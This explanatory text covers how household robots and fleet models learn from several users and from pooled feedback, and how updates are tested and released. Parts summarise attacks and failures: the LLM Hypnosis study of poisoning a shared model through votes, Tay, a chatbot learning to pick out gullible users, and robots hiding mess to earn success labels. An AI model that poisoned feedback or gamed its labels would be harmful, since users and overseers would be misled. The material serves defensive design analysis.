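People can also mislead a robot that learns by watching them. Suppose it copies the average share of the counter that Ana and Ben leave free when they tidy up. Ana wants 80% free and Ben wants 40%, so honest demonstrations lead to 60%. Ben can work out what to show the robot to get his way:

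share Ben shows = 2 × share he wants − share Ana shows = 2 × 40 − 80 = 0

If he covers the whole counter with shopping, the average falls to 40%, exactly what he wants. If Ana responds by leaving the whole counter free, the robot settles on 50%, based on two demonstrations that don't show what either person actually wants.

Fickinger and colleagues used a more general version of this formula to criticize a common method of learning from demonstrations. In their simulation, two people each showed the robot a path through a small grid. One person did best by being honest when the other wanted similar things, but by misleading the robot when the other wanted something different. So the robot can't assume that someone who taught it honestly alongside one person will do so alongside another.

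### Making a lie cost something

In an assistance game, a robot helps someone without knowing exactly what that person wants, so the person has an incentive to teach it well. When the robot helps several people, which Fickinger and colleagues call a multi-principal assistance game, each person has an incentive to steer it toward their own wishes and away from the others'. The researchers reduce that incentive by having people teach through demonstrations that also affect the person giving them.

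Suppose Ana, Ben and the grandmother don't vote in an app. Each puts away one week's shopping in the place they claim to prefer, and then the robot takes over and uses the place that got the most votes. If Ben cares as much about his own week as about what the robot does afterwards, the totals are:

honest: 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83

pretending to prefer the table: 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.80

He now does slightly better by being honest. If the table were worth 0.48 to him and the bench 0.02, pretending would still be better, at 0.96. In a follow-up also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) calculated how often lying can benefit a voter in this kind of vote. When the votes have no consequences, it can help for one third of all possible preferences. When a person's own demonstration counts as much as the robot's later behaviour, that falls to one ninth. Their real-world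 example of the problem is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. In less than 24 hours, pranksters taught it to make racist comments, and they faced no consequences for the extreme messages they sent.

The researchers also prove that a person never gains by lying if the demonstration matters enough. If no option is worth more than 1 to anyone, and the smallest gap between anyone's first and second choice is 0.1, a person's own demonstration has to count for more than 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 times as much as the robot's later behaviour. With a household robot, the later behaviour is likely to matter more. The robot may put away the shopping every week for years, so Ben loses very little by pretending for one week. People also buy a robot to avoid doing the chore themselves. The method therefore suits chores that the household goes on sharing with the robot.

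The calculation also gives everyone the same total value to divide among the options, so Ben can't claim that the counter matters a thousand times more to him than to anyone else. And it assumes that people know what the others want and work out their best response. Few families will do that over groceries, but a child can learn by trial and error that the robot gives in to whoever makes the most fuss.

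### Language models and stated ranks

A household robot will probably rely on a language model to notice when two requests conflict and to apply the household's chosen rule. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on such conflicts using their benchmark, Muses-Bench. In one task, a model receives requests from several imaginary office workers at once, each with a stated rank. A chief executive might want to stop a project that an engineer wants to continue. The model has to choose which requests to accept and then carry them out, including details that software can check, such as a 100-word limit on a report. Nearly all the models were less accurate when the requests conflicted.

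| Model | Accuracy when requests agree | Accuracy when requests conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.2% | 86.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2% | 91.2% |

Confusion between people may explain only part of the drop. Yang and colleagues reran the conflicting cases on four models, showing them only the top-ranked people's requests, one person at a time. Accuracy rose by 11.0 percentage points for Qwen3-30B and 5.8 for GPT-4o mini, barely changed for GPT-5.2 and fell by 7.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. So the other people's requests can't have been the main difficulty for the last two models.

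Spelling out the rule didn't reliably help either. The researchers gave the same four models a list of everyone's role and rank, and a procedure for settling conflicts. Qwen3-30B improved by 7.3 points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse by 5.8, and the other two showed no clear change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also lost 6.7 points when people with junior job titles held the highest stated authority. A robot with the same tendency might side with Ana even after the family had put the grandmother in charge of Sunday lunch.

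In another task, the models had to arrange meetings. When a single organiser spoke for everyone, success rose by 15 to 32 points, even though the participants' calendars were the same. Most models also did worse when participants revealed their constraints only if asked. For the sealant case, this suggests the software should collect everyone's wishes and reasons in one list before deciding where the bags go.

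A third task is relevant to homes with a controlling partner. Models had to protect confidential information from people who kept asking for it, sometimes with false claims of authority, while still giving it to those entitled to see it. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to an answer. A robot with the first weakness might eventually reveal where somebody had been that afternoon, and one with the second might refuse to tell the grandmother about her own appointment.

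Muses-Bench doesn't test homes, physical actions or learning over time. It also fixes the ranks in advance, which Yang and colleagues describe as a parameter of the benchmark, not a recommendation. They think authority in real use should come from explicit arrangements such as ownership, delegation and consent, and that people should be able to contest a decision. GLM-5.3's result suggests that the best models can follow a stated ranking quite well in text, but Ana and Ben have never stated one.

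### Four systems for several users

MAP, the system by Lee and colleagues, divides the work among three programs based on language models. One breaks a request into smaller questions, another looks up stored preferences, and a planner settles conflicts and explains its choices so that users can correct them. If the lookup misses Ana's instruction, MAP detects no conflict, and the bags go into the sealant. In tests with 60 rules and 12 conflicts per scenario, a single GPT-4 program found only about half of the preferences and schedules, and in the worst scenario it resolved about 30% of the conflicts. MAP did much better, but the researcher who designed the scenarios also wrote the reference answers.

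Twelve people then used MAP on a website to plan for imaginary residents, colleagues or housemates. Ten thought that settling conflicts was a suitable job for AI. Seven ran into problems such as missed rules, wrongly detected conflicts and inconsistent decisions. One complained that MAP sometimes put their preferences ahead of a roommate's and sometimes did the opposite. An inconsistent robot would be especially confusing in a home, because Ben couldn't tell whether it had changed its rule or forgotten the sealant.

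*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* uses gradual argumentation, which gives every reason a number and so makes decisions easier to inspect. Each option and each reason starts with a base score between 0 and 1, and reasons can support or attack an option. The software adds up the strengths of an option's supporters and subtracts those of its attackers to get E. If E is positive, the option gets stronger:

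strength = base score + (1 − base score) × E² ÷ (1 + E²)

If E is negative, the option's strength falls below its base score by base score × E² ÷ (1 + E²). Suppose the table, the counter and every reason have a base score of 0.5. Ana's warning and the robot's camera image of the wet sealant both support the table and attack the counter. Ben's reason, that the counter is nearer, supports the counter and attacks the table. For the table, E is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so its strength rises to 0.6. For the counter, E is −0.5, so its strength falls to 0.4, and the robot uses the table.

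Ben can reverse this by adding "the ice cream is melting" and "I always put them there". He then has three reasons against two, so the counter scores 0.6 to 0.4. The designers recognise that users might manipulate the result and suggest adding a layer to detect manipulation. The robot also can't yet extract reasons from what people say, so somebody would have to think of wet sealant in advance.

The designers applied the method to a robot that assesses frailty in older people. If a test goes wrong, the patient and the caregiver may disagree about repeating it. They calculated the robot's decision for every combination of reasons, 128 when the patient wanted to repeat the test and 262,144 when the caregiver did. When the patient wanted to repeat it and the robot had detected a risk of falling, the decision was never to repeat it, whatever other reasons applied. This is cautious, but it means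 that no argument from the patient could succeed in that situation. In one worked example, the robot changed its decision because the strengths were 0.505 and 0.495. With such a small margin, it would do better to ask. All these results are calculated, and the designers say the system still needs testing in real settings.

*COMMET* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) focuses on detecting conflicts while the robot is working, such as when it has to put an apple in a sink where someone is washing their hands. The researchers collected 1,759 examples and set aside 224 for testing. COMMET classified 87.3% of situations correctly, compared with 73.6% for GPT-4o, but only 77.2% of those that contained a conflict. It uses only the robot's current task and what the robot sees and hears at that moment, so it could easily miss an instruction that Ana gave three hours earlier.

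COMMET also serves one user and treats everyone else as a possible disturbance. The user chooses a response to each of 20 example conflicts, and GPT-4o uses these choices to predict what the user would want in a new conflict. If Ben is the user and Ana shouts "not there!" from the door, COMMET would treat her warning as an interruption and handle it the way Ben prefers, which could mean ignoring her.

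Agora-4B, by Chandra and Navneet, is a language model in a phone and web app. Twelve people, including children, older adults and people with ADHD, helped to design it in a workshop. Another 36 tested it and rated it 4.2 out of 5 on average. Its fairness is hard to judge because the published figures differ. The abstract lists 90%, compared with 85% for systems that combine several models, while the introduction lists 82% and 61%. In a separate evaluation, partly scored by another language model, Agora-4B got 85.27 out of 100, and the general-purpose model the researchers built it from got 84.83.

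In Chandra and Navneet's main demonstration, it is midnight and a child wants to play, one adult wants to celebrate, another wants quiet, and an older person wants everything switched off. The app gives each of them a separate, sympathetic reply. This is much easier for a chat app than for a robot, which can't put the same four bags in a different place for each person.

### Recording the decision

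Even if the robot settles the conflict well, it can learn the wrong lesson from it. Suppose it has learned that groceries go on the counter, with a score of 0.8, and each judgement moves that score halfway towards +1 or −1. Following Ben's order, it reaches for the counter just as Ana comes home and shouts "no!" The new score is:

0.8 + 0.5 × (−1 − 0.8) = −0.1

The following Saturday the sealant is dry, but the robot puts the groceries on the table. It has learned to treat Ben's instruction as an error, although only the timing was wrong.

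To prevent this, the software should store the conflict as a single event and leave the score unchanged. The entry could be "Saturday 18:05. Ben: groceries on the counter. Ana, 15:00: keep the counter clear, sealant wet until 21:00. Used the table, because Ana's job was still in progress. Ben's request is valid again from 21:00." Because the entry includes the end time, the robot goes back to using the counter without anyone reteaching it. If the maker trains on the event, the data has to include the wet sealant, so that the robot learns to avoid the counter only while the sealant is wet.

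The entry should also record whether Ben changed his mind when he heard about the sealant. If he did, he hasn't lost a dispute, and the event shouldn't count in the household's turn-taking. If he still wanted the counter, his grumbling is feedback on the rule and shouldn't affect how the robot carries bags. If Ben loses nine out of ten real disagreements in a month, the app could suggest that he and Ana agree on a different rule.

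Ben may also move the bags to the counter himself. While the conflict is unresolved, the software should record this as evidence of what he wants, not as a correction. The robot should tell him about the sealant if it hasn't already.

The overruled instruction should stay in the app's list under Ben's name, and the nightly summary must not shorten the event to "groceries: table". If the maker collects a recording of that evening, it should also collect the list entry, because the video alone would show only a robot disobeying Ben.

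## Pooling feedback from many homes into one shared model

If the maker trains a fleet model, feedback from Ana and Ben's kitchen affects robots in other homes. Each robot records its individual attempts at chores, called episodes. People label the episodes as successes or failures, or take over and correct the robot. The maker trains one policy on the episodes from all the homes and installs it on every robot. The robots' next attempts then become the next training data.

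A mistake can reinforce itself. If an update makes robots slightly more likely to push plates into a cupboard, the next batch of recordings will contain more evenings when they did so, and families who look only at the counter will approve.

### Ninety-six robots and one label per episode

In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran this loop on up to 96 two-armed robots from the Chinese maker AgiBot. The robots worked at tables on five tasks: putting flowers in a vase, folding a T-shirt, plugging in a phone charger, screwing a stool together, and packing a phone and its accessories into a box. For each task, people first taught a shared policy by demonstrating the movements and taking over when a robot went wrong. After that, operators only watched for safety, reset the table and gave each episode one label, success or failure.

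The policy then learned by imitating the robots' own successful runs. It never imitated a failed run, but the software used the failures to choose what to practise. It took up to three seconds of recording from just before the end of a failed run and compared the camera images and joint positions with the stored successes. It then picked the ten closest matches, added a second on either side and raised the priority of the actions in them:

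new priority = 0.88 × old priority + share of the action that lies inside a match

Each action covers about one second and starts with a priority of 0.5. Suppose robots keep dropping the lid of the phone box, and five failures in a row match the same moment in a successful run. The priority of the action at that moment rises to 4.2, while the priority of an action that matches none of the failures falls to 0.26. Training then uses the first action about 16 times as often as the second.

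| Task | Robots in training | Success before | Success after | People steering the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Phone charger | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Phone packaging | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |

Each percentage comes from 120 attempts. The policies ran on two robots that had supplied no training data, so the learned behaviour transferred to other robots of the same model.

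On phone packaging, training with four robots lowered the success rate from 79.2% to 50.8%, and training with eight lowered it to 70.8%, while training with 16 raised it to 86.7%. Every robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also had more episodes, and the effects of fleet size and extra data can't be separated. When 16 robots trained on their successes without giving priority to any of them, the success rate fell to 64.2%. Imitating successful runs can therefore make a policy worse even when trained operators supply the labels.

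The setting was very different from Ana's kitchen. The 96-robot run lasted one working day, and all the robots did the same task. They produced 9,834 episodes and sent them to the cloud over a dedicated 30-gigabit link. One phone-packaging episode takes up 1.58 GB, which would take more than ten minutes to upload over a home connection at 20 megabits per second. The researchers also had written criteria for their test trials. In phone packaging, a robot failed if it skipped a step, closed its gripper on nothing three times in a row or made no progress for more than eight seconds. The operators presumably applied similar standards during training, but a family tapping a thumbs-up has no written criteria to follow.

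### What a wrong "success" would do

Yu and colleagues report no test with deliberately wrong labels, so the effect of a wrong label has to be inferred from the design. Suppose Ben labels an evening a success after the robot pushes everything into the cupboard. The recording joins the successful runs, and training treats every action in it as worth imitating, including the moment when the robot puts raw chicken among the clean plates. If a robot in another home fails while holding a plate in front of an open cupboard, the software may select Ben's recording as one of the closest matches and train on that moment more often.

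A wrong "failure" label does less harm than a wrong "success". If Ana is in a bad mood and rejects a good run, training loses one example and some practice is wasted on a moment that didn't need it.

A single wrong label also drops out eventually, because the software keeps only recent successes. But if many families make the same mistake, it can grow. Suppose robots use the cupboard on 5% of evenings. Families label 95% of those evenings successes, but only 80% of the evenings when the robot puts everything away, because it sometimes breaks a glass or takes too long. If each new policy reproduces the mix of successful runs it learned from, the ratio of cupboard evenings to proper ones grows in every round by a factor of:

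0.95 ÷ 0.80 = 1.19

After 10 rounds, robots use the cupboard on 23% of evenings, and after 20 rounds on 62%.

Families who open the cupboard can stop this. If one family in six looks inside and labels the evening a failure, the cupboard's success rate falls to 0.95 × 5/6, or about 79%, just below the 80% for putting everything away, so training slowly removes the habit. Pooling helps here because Ana's checking also protects families who never look. The protection fails if the policy learns to tell the homes apart, as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues learned to identify gullible users. A robot sees the kitchen it is working in, so it could learn to use the cupboard only in kitchens that look like Ben's.

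### Filtering takeovers

With takeovers, the maker also has to deal with clumsy steering. In the first stage of their training, Yu and colleagues used takeovers only from episodes that ended in success, and marked each frame as the robot's or the person's. They then filtered the recordings:

- An action counts only if a person controlled the robot for the whole second it covers.
- The software skips the first moments of each takeover, when operators may hesitate or jerk the arm.
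- In each training batch, the software ignores the examples that the policy predicts worst. The researchers had noticed that about 5–10% of examples stood out in this way.

Ana's detour over the tap to avoid a glass would come in the middle of her takeover, and the episode would end well, so the first two filters would keep it. The third filter may remove the detour because it is unusual, but it may also remove the grandmother's careful way of tilting a heavy pan, which is just as unusual but correct. The researchers acknowledge that a large prediction error doesn't by itself show that the person made a mistake.

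Pooling takeovers can dilute the influence of one person's habits. When the researchers trained on takeovers from a single robot, success on other robots fell from 15.8% to 0.8% with the phone charger and from 63.3% to 1.7% with the stool. They suspect that the policy had adapted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's style. With eight robots, success rose to 59.2% with the charger and 80.0% with the stool. With 16 robots, however, the stool result dropped back to 63.3%, possibly because people could not supervise that many robots closely enough.

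Operators also differ in skill. Six people each steered the robots through a phone-packaging task 20 times, and their success rates ranged from 25% to 95%. The range is probably at least as wide among owners using a phone and a headset.

### Learning from good and bad runs

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a method that also learns from failed runs. They work at Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, and call the method RECAP. As in the 96-robot study, people label each episode a success or a failure. The software subtracts 1 for each step the robot takes and a large penalty if the episode fails. A second neural network learns to predict the remaining total from any point in a task, and the software uses its predictions to calculate each action's advantage over what the robot usually does:

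advantage = reward during the action + expected reward afterwards − expected reward before

Suppose the network predicts that the robot needs 20 more steps to put a plate in the rack. The robot takes 5 steps, and the network then predicts 10 more. The advantage is −5 − 10 + 20 = 5, so the action saved 5 steps. The software marks the action as positive if its advantage is above a threshold and as negative otherwise. The policy trains on both kinds of action with their marks. When the robot works, the software gives the policy the positive mark to request positive actions.

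The final policies succeeded in more than 90% of attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts, making espresso and assembling boxes. On espresso and on a harder laundry task with many kinds of garment, practice on the robots more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

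One test shows how strongly the labels shape behaviour. The researchers counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if its collar was centred and faced up, and they began each attempt with the shirt in a position from which the starting policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no takeovers or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. If strict labels can remove a specific fault this efficiently, careless labels could presumably add one just as efficiently.

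RECAP would be more likely to learn the cupboard shortcut than a method that only copies successes. If Ben labels both kinds of evening a success, RECAP rates the shortcut higher because it takes fewer steps. It also marks every human correction as positive, whatever the second network predicts. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable if experts always correct the robot well, but they write that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. If Ben took over and shoved the plates into the cupboard himself, RECAP would record that as a good action.

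In the 96-robot study, a version of RECAP reached only 75.0% on phone packaging, lower than the policy it started from. But Yu and colleagues had changed parts of RECAP and ran a single round on about 1,400 recordings, far fewer than their own method got from 96 robots. So the comparison is weak evidence about which method would work better in homes.

### Random mistakes and shared blind spots

Makers may hope that wrong labels will cancel out across thousands of homes. That depends on whether the mistakes are independent. Suppose staff compare 1,000 labels with complete recordings and find that 100 are wrong. If the mistakes are random, the maker knows the error rate to within about 2 percentage points:

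margin = 2 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 1,000) = 0.019

With 100,000 labels, the margin shrinks to 0.2 points. The maker can then correct for the mistakes. If families label 74% of evenings a success and one label in ten is flipped, the true success rate is:

(0.74 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 2 × 0.1) = 0.80

Tien and colleagues showed with their robots that random mistakes can still do damage during training. But if three people independently label the same episode and the software follows the majority, the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%.

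Suppose the labels contain no random mistakes. The robot puts everything away on 80% of evenings, hides things in the cupboard on 10% and visibly fails on 10%. If nobody opens the cupboard, families label 90% of evenings a success. With 1,000 labels, the maker can estimate the rate of success labels to within 2 percentage points, and with 100,000 to within 0.2. The estimate gets more precise but stays 10 points above the robot's true success rate. Having three people label each evening doesn't help if they all look only at the counter, and neither does having staff check the labels against video that shows only the counter.

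Real mistakes will often be somewhere in between, because the labels from one home tend to be wrong in the same way. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating how many independent labels the data is worth:

independent labels = labels ÷ (1 + (labels per home − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if one mistake in a home doesn't change the chance of another there, and 1 if each home is either always right or always wrong. Suppose 20 homes send 50 labels each and the correlation is 0.2. The 1,000 labels then measure the error rate about as precisely as 93 independent labels would, and the margin of error grows from 2 percentage points to 6. A maker that wants to measure the error rate therefore learns more from one label in each of 1,000 homes than from 50 in each of 20.

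### Who sends the feedback

Most owners will probably give few ratings, like the users of Meta's chatbot. If 1% of 10,000 homes rate their robots, the ratings from those 100 homes will also shape how the robots behave in the other 9,900.

That would be acceptable if the 100 were typical. But suppose the robot announces "All done!" after every chore, and 3,000 of the 10,000 families like it. People who enjoy the robot's chatter may also enjoy rating it, so 2.4% of them respond, compared with 0.4% of the others:

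families who like it: 3,000 × 0.024 = 72

families who don't: 7,000 × 0.004 = 28

The ratings show 72% approval when the true figure is 30%. In a fleet of 100,000 homes with the same habits, the maker would get 1,000 ratings and still see 72%. It could adjust for known differences between homes, such as the country or the number of residents, but it doesn't know who likes chatter until it asks. A better method is to choose households at random, ask each one short question and remind those that don't answer. A few hundred answers gathered this way give a more accurate estimate of approval than thousands of ratings from enthusiasts.

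Privacy choices can also skew the training data. A family that refuses to share recordings still gets the shared policy but contributes nothing to it. If families with young children refuse more often, the data will underrepresent homes with toys on the floor.

A method that imitates only successes also gets few examples from the homes where the robot does worst. In the 96-robot run, two robots succeeded in most of their episodes and two others failed in most of theirs. In private homes, the robots that fail most might be the ones in small, dark or crowded kitchens. Their failures would still influence what the policy practises, but most of the movements would come from easier rooms. The maker should therefore compare success rates between types of home, because a good average can hide a group of kitchens where the robot hardly works.

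### How Alexa learned from rephrased requests

Amazon has already used pooled household feedback in its Alexa voice assistant. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that learned from people rephrasing their requests. If someone says "play maj and dragons" and Alexa finds no such artist, they may try again with "play imagine dragons". The system looked for such patterns in three months of anonymised records from millions of customers, grouping requests made no more than 45 seconds apart.

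It counted a conversation as a failure if the customer interrupted Alexa, for example by saying "stop", or gave up after Alexa couldn't handle a request. Everything else counted as a success. Suppose 10% of people who say "play maj and dragons" end up satisfied without rephrasing. Another 60% go on to say "play imagine dragons", and 90% of conversations end well after that. The software compares:

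original wording: 0.10

through the new wording: 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

The second figure is higher, so Alexa will silently replace the first wording with the second for everyone. Amazon updated the list of replacements daily. In live tests, the system reduced failures by more than 30% for the requests it changed and improved about 12 requests for every one it made worse.

Amazon had some protection against bad replacements. Each one needed evidence from a minimum number of customers, and a separate program blocked it if it led to more trouble than the original wording. But both the system and that program could miss dissatisfaction that customers didn't express. If Alexa plays the wrong song and the customer puts up with it, the system records a success. A robot using the same rule would count the grandmother's silence about her missing tea as approval, and would make the same mistake in every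 home where somebody keeps quiet.

The replacements also changed later feedback. In *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*, Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022) give the example of Alexa mishearing requests for the song "Team" as "play theme". The system learns to replace this with "play team by lorde", and customers stop complaining. The records now show that "play theme" works well, so the system drops the replacement. The complaints return, the system relearns the replacement, and the cycle repeats. If the system instead always counts what follows a replacement against the original wording, a bad replacement can make a good request look faulty.

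The 2022 version distinguishes what the customer said from what Alexa substituted, and compares results with and without the substitution. Ponnusamy and colleagues report that this reduced failures by up to 31% and let the system adapt faster when customers' preferences changed.

A fleet of robots could go through the same cycle. Suppose an update teaches every robot to leave half-full cups alone, and complaints about cups stop. If the maker trains the next version only on recent complaints, the data will no longer support that lesson, and robots may start clearing half-full cups again. To prevent this, the maker should store the policy version and the active preferences with every piece of feedback. The maker can then see that the complaints stopped because of the update, and keep the original examples in the training data.

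### When one user votes for everyone

A shared model also lets one person influence how everyone else's robot behaves. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) showed that a user who can only prompt a language model and vote on its responses can change the answers other people get after the next round of training.

In one experiment, a tenth of the 2,000 training examples came from the malicious user. The model then preferred invented claims about made-up things in up to 65% of test questions, compared with 5% before. In another, the user tried to plant false financial news. With 10,000 ordinary ratings and no malicious ones, the model preferred the false headline in 32% of questions. Adding 1,000 malicious ratings raised this to 73%. The user could also make the model more likely to write insecure computer code. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so a maker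 relying on such a test would have missed the changes. A 2026 conference version of *LLM Hypnosis* reports that the effect also appears with a second training method.

These results come from a small model with 7 billion parameters, not a product in use. The questions offered only two answers, and the researchers simulated the ordinary ratings with data the model had already trained on. They did not remove suspicious ratings before training. In the experiment with 11,000 ratings, the malicious user supplied about 9% of them, which is a large share. In a fleet of 10,000 homes that each send one rating an evening, one home would have to send about 1,000 in an evening to reach that share, which would be possible if the maker did not limit the number of ratings per home.

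Users can cause this damage without malice. A child who has discovered that the robot dances after every thumbs-up could send hundreds of ratings in an afternoon, and the maker's software can't detect the reason for them.

### Limiting what one home can change

A cap on ratings per home is the simplest defence. If 99 homes send 5 ratings each and one sends 505, that one home supplies just over half of the total. With a cap of 10, its share falls to 2%. The cap also reduces the influence of people with good reason to comment a lot, such as an older man who lives alone and relies on the robot all day. The maker could limit this effect by applying the cap to each chore separately. Reports of danger shouldn't count towards the cap. If one family reports that the robot left a gas burner on, a person at the company needs to see that report even if no other home has sent one. Somebody who controls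 many accounts can still get around the cap.

Amazon adds a lesson to the shared model only after a minimum number of customers have taught it. This stops one household's oddities from spreading, but it also means the model never learns to meet needs that only a few homes have.

The maker can also give more weight to homes whose labels have been reliable. If mistakes are independent, the best weight for a success-or-failure label is:

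weight = ln(share of labels that are right ÷ share that are wrong)

A home whose labels are right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.9, one whose labels are right 70% of the time gets 0.85, and one whose labels are guesses gets 0. Reliability is hard to measure. If the software measures it by agreement with the majority, and most families never open the cupboard, the family that does will look unreliable and lose influence. The maker should instead compare labels with a set of episodes that staff have checked completely, including the cupboards. This checking costs money, and the weights will be rough for homes with only a few checked labels.

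Outlier checks, like the third takeover filter, flag data that differs from the rest. They can catch a broken sensor or a child at the controls, but not the cupboard problem, because once most robots use that cupboard, the data showing it is no longer unusual. They also tend to discard data from homes with unusual needs. If 3% of homes have low shelves because someone there uses a wheelchair, a filter that removes the strangest 5% of recordings could remove most of their recordings, and the shared policy would keep reaching for shelves that aren't there. It would be better to have a person review the outliers before anyone deletes them.

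A maker can keep some lessons out of the shared model by giving each home a local adapter, such as its own LoRA addition. Both bad and good lessons then stay in the home that taught them. If Ana's robot learns that a cold glass can crack under hot water, robots in other homes have to learn it separately, perhaps by breaking a glass. One home may also produce too little data to train an adapter well. The poor results after training on takeovers from one robot don't show how well a local adapter would work, because the researchers tested those policies on other robots, not the one that supplied the data. The results do suggest that a maker shouldn't copy one home's adapter to the whole fleet.

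The most useful division may be between skills and tastes. Holding a wet plate without dropping it is a skill that almost everyone wants the robot to have. Whether plates go on the high shelf or the low one is a matter of taste. Pooling tastes averages conflicting preferences and counts unintended signals as preferences, which causes trouble even within one family. The maker can train the shared model on skills and store tastes separately in each home.

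However, a recording of the robot successfully putting plates on the high shelf teaches both the grip and the household's choice of shelf. One remedy is to include the household's rule in the instruction during training, for example "put the plates away, high shelf". The policy can then learn to follow the instruction without learning that plates belong up high. This works only for rules that the software has recorded, and many households never state theirs. The maker also still has to choose a default shelf for a new owner's robot to use before anyone has taught it.

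None of these defences corrects a mistake that most homes share. To correct one, the maker has to check what happened in the kitchen without relying on ratings. It could choose 1,000 episodes at random, with the families' consent, and have staff look at images of the cupboards, the fridge and the bin. If about one in ten ends with a hidden mess, the sample would measure that rate to within 2 percentage points, whether the fleet has 10,000 homes or a million. Families that refuse cameras in their cupboards would be missing from the sample, so the maker could ask them to open the doors themselves on a randomly chosen evening and report what they find.

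## Testing, releasing and withdrawing a fleet-wide update

A maker that has collected feedback from 10,000 homes has to train a new version of the fleet model and decide whether to install it everywhere. A fault that gets through will reach every home within days or weeks. A careful maker would freeze the training data, replay old tasks, test in unfamiliar homes and run the new version in the background alongside the old one. It would then release the update in stages, monitor it, and halt the release or restore the old version if something went wrong.

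### Tests before the release

The maker freezes the data by adding no feedback after a set date and recording what it will use. The record lists each episode with its label, its home, the policy version and stored preferences active at the time, and the filters that removed other episodes. Staff can compare this record with the one for the previous version. They might notice that one home sent 400 thumbs-ups in an afternoon, or that a filter dropped most of the homes with low shelves. But they will miss the evenings when Ben's robot hid everything in the cupboard, because those episodes look like any other success.

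The record is most useful when the maker later wants to trace a bad habit to the episodes the robot learned it from and retrain without them. Changing one thing at a time also makes the cause of a bad habit easier to find. OpenAI combined several changes in the GPT-4o update and could only estimate afterwards which of them had made the model flatter people.

Next, the new version repeats chores that earlier versions could do, in simulation or in a test kitchen. This can reveal catastrophic forgetting, but a total score can hide it. Suppose the old version passes 480 of 500 test chores and the new one passes 485. The new version may have fixed 15 chores and broken 10, and one of the broken ones may be leaving a half-full cup alone. The maker should therefore look at every chore that changed from a pass to a fail, and repeat it several times in case the failure was due to chance. Old video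 can't replace these runs, because it doesn't show what would happen once the new version moves the arm differently. The tests also cover only the situations that somebody thought to include, so every incident from a real home, such as the raw chicken left out after the birthday party, should become a permanent test.

A robot can pass these tests because it has learned the test kitchens. The next tests should take place in homes that supplied no training data, and staff should open the cupboards afterwards. The number of homes matters more than the number of chores. If a fault appears in one kitchen in 20, tests in ten borrowed kitchens will miss it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), however many chores the robot does in each. Short visits also can't show how a family and its robot will adapt to each other over several months.

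The last test, called shadow mode, runs the new version in customers' homes without letting it move anything. The old version controls the robot, while the new one receives the same camera images and instructions and calculates what it would have done. If the old version leaves the grandmother's cup by the kettle and the new one would have picked it up, the software records the difference for staff to review, provided the family has agreed to that. Shadow mode can find unexpected differences in thousands of kitchens at no physical risk.

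Shadow mode can't show the consequences of a movement, though. Nobody knows whether the cup would have spilled, and Ana can't say "no" to a movement that never happened. Shadow mode also misses any fault that both versions share. If both would push the plates into the cupboard, the software records nothing because they agree.

### What a first day without incidents proves

In a staged release, the maker installs the update on a small share of robots first. Suppose 300 robots do ten tasks each on the first day and nothing goes wrong. If each task has the same small probability p of an incident, then:

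chance of no incidents in 3,000 tasks = (1 − p)^3,000

With p at 1 in 1,000, this chance is about 5%. The maker can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three:

upper limit after no incidents = 3 ÷ number of tasks = 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.001

If 10,000 robots each do ten tasks a day, the fleet performs 100,000 tasks daily, so the first day's result is compatible with up to 100 incidents a day across the fleet. The true number may be zero, but 3,000 tasks are too few to show that.

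Lowering the limit to one incident a day would take 300,000 tasks without an incident, which would take the first 300 robots 100 days. Widening the release to 3,000 robots would cut the time to ten days but expose ten times as many families to the update. Even a fairly common fault can go unnoticed on the first day. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, there is only a 26% chance of an incident in the first 3,000 tasks, but the whole fleet would have about ten incidents a day.

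Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the incident is. A hundred dropped spoons a day across 10,000 homes would be a nuisance, but one pan of hot oil spilled near a child would be a disaster. The evidence is also weakest for rare tasks. If one task in 100 involves a hot pan, the first day includes only 30 such tasks, and the upper limit on their incident rate is about 1 in 10. No practical first stage can rule out rare, severe accidents, so the restrictions on force, speed and hot liquids should be set outside the learned policy and stay the same in every version.

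Tasks in one home also resemble each other. With ten tasks per home and a correlation of 0.2, the formula from the previous section makes 3,000 tasks equivalent to about 1,070 independent ones. That raises the limit from 100 incidents a day to roughly 280.

### Which homes go first

The calculation holds only if the first 300 homes resemble the other 9,700. Employees and enthusiasts are the easiest to recruit, but they may have larger kitchens, fewer small children and more patience with a misbehaving robot. If none of them uses a wheelchair, the first stage won't show how the update affects people who need things kept on low shelves, however long it runs.

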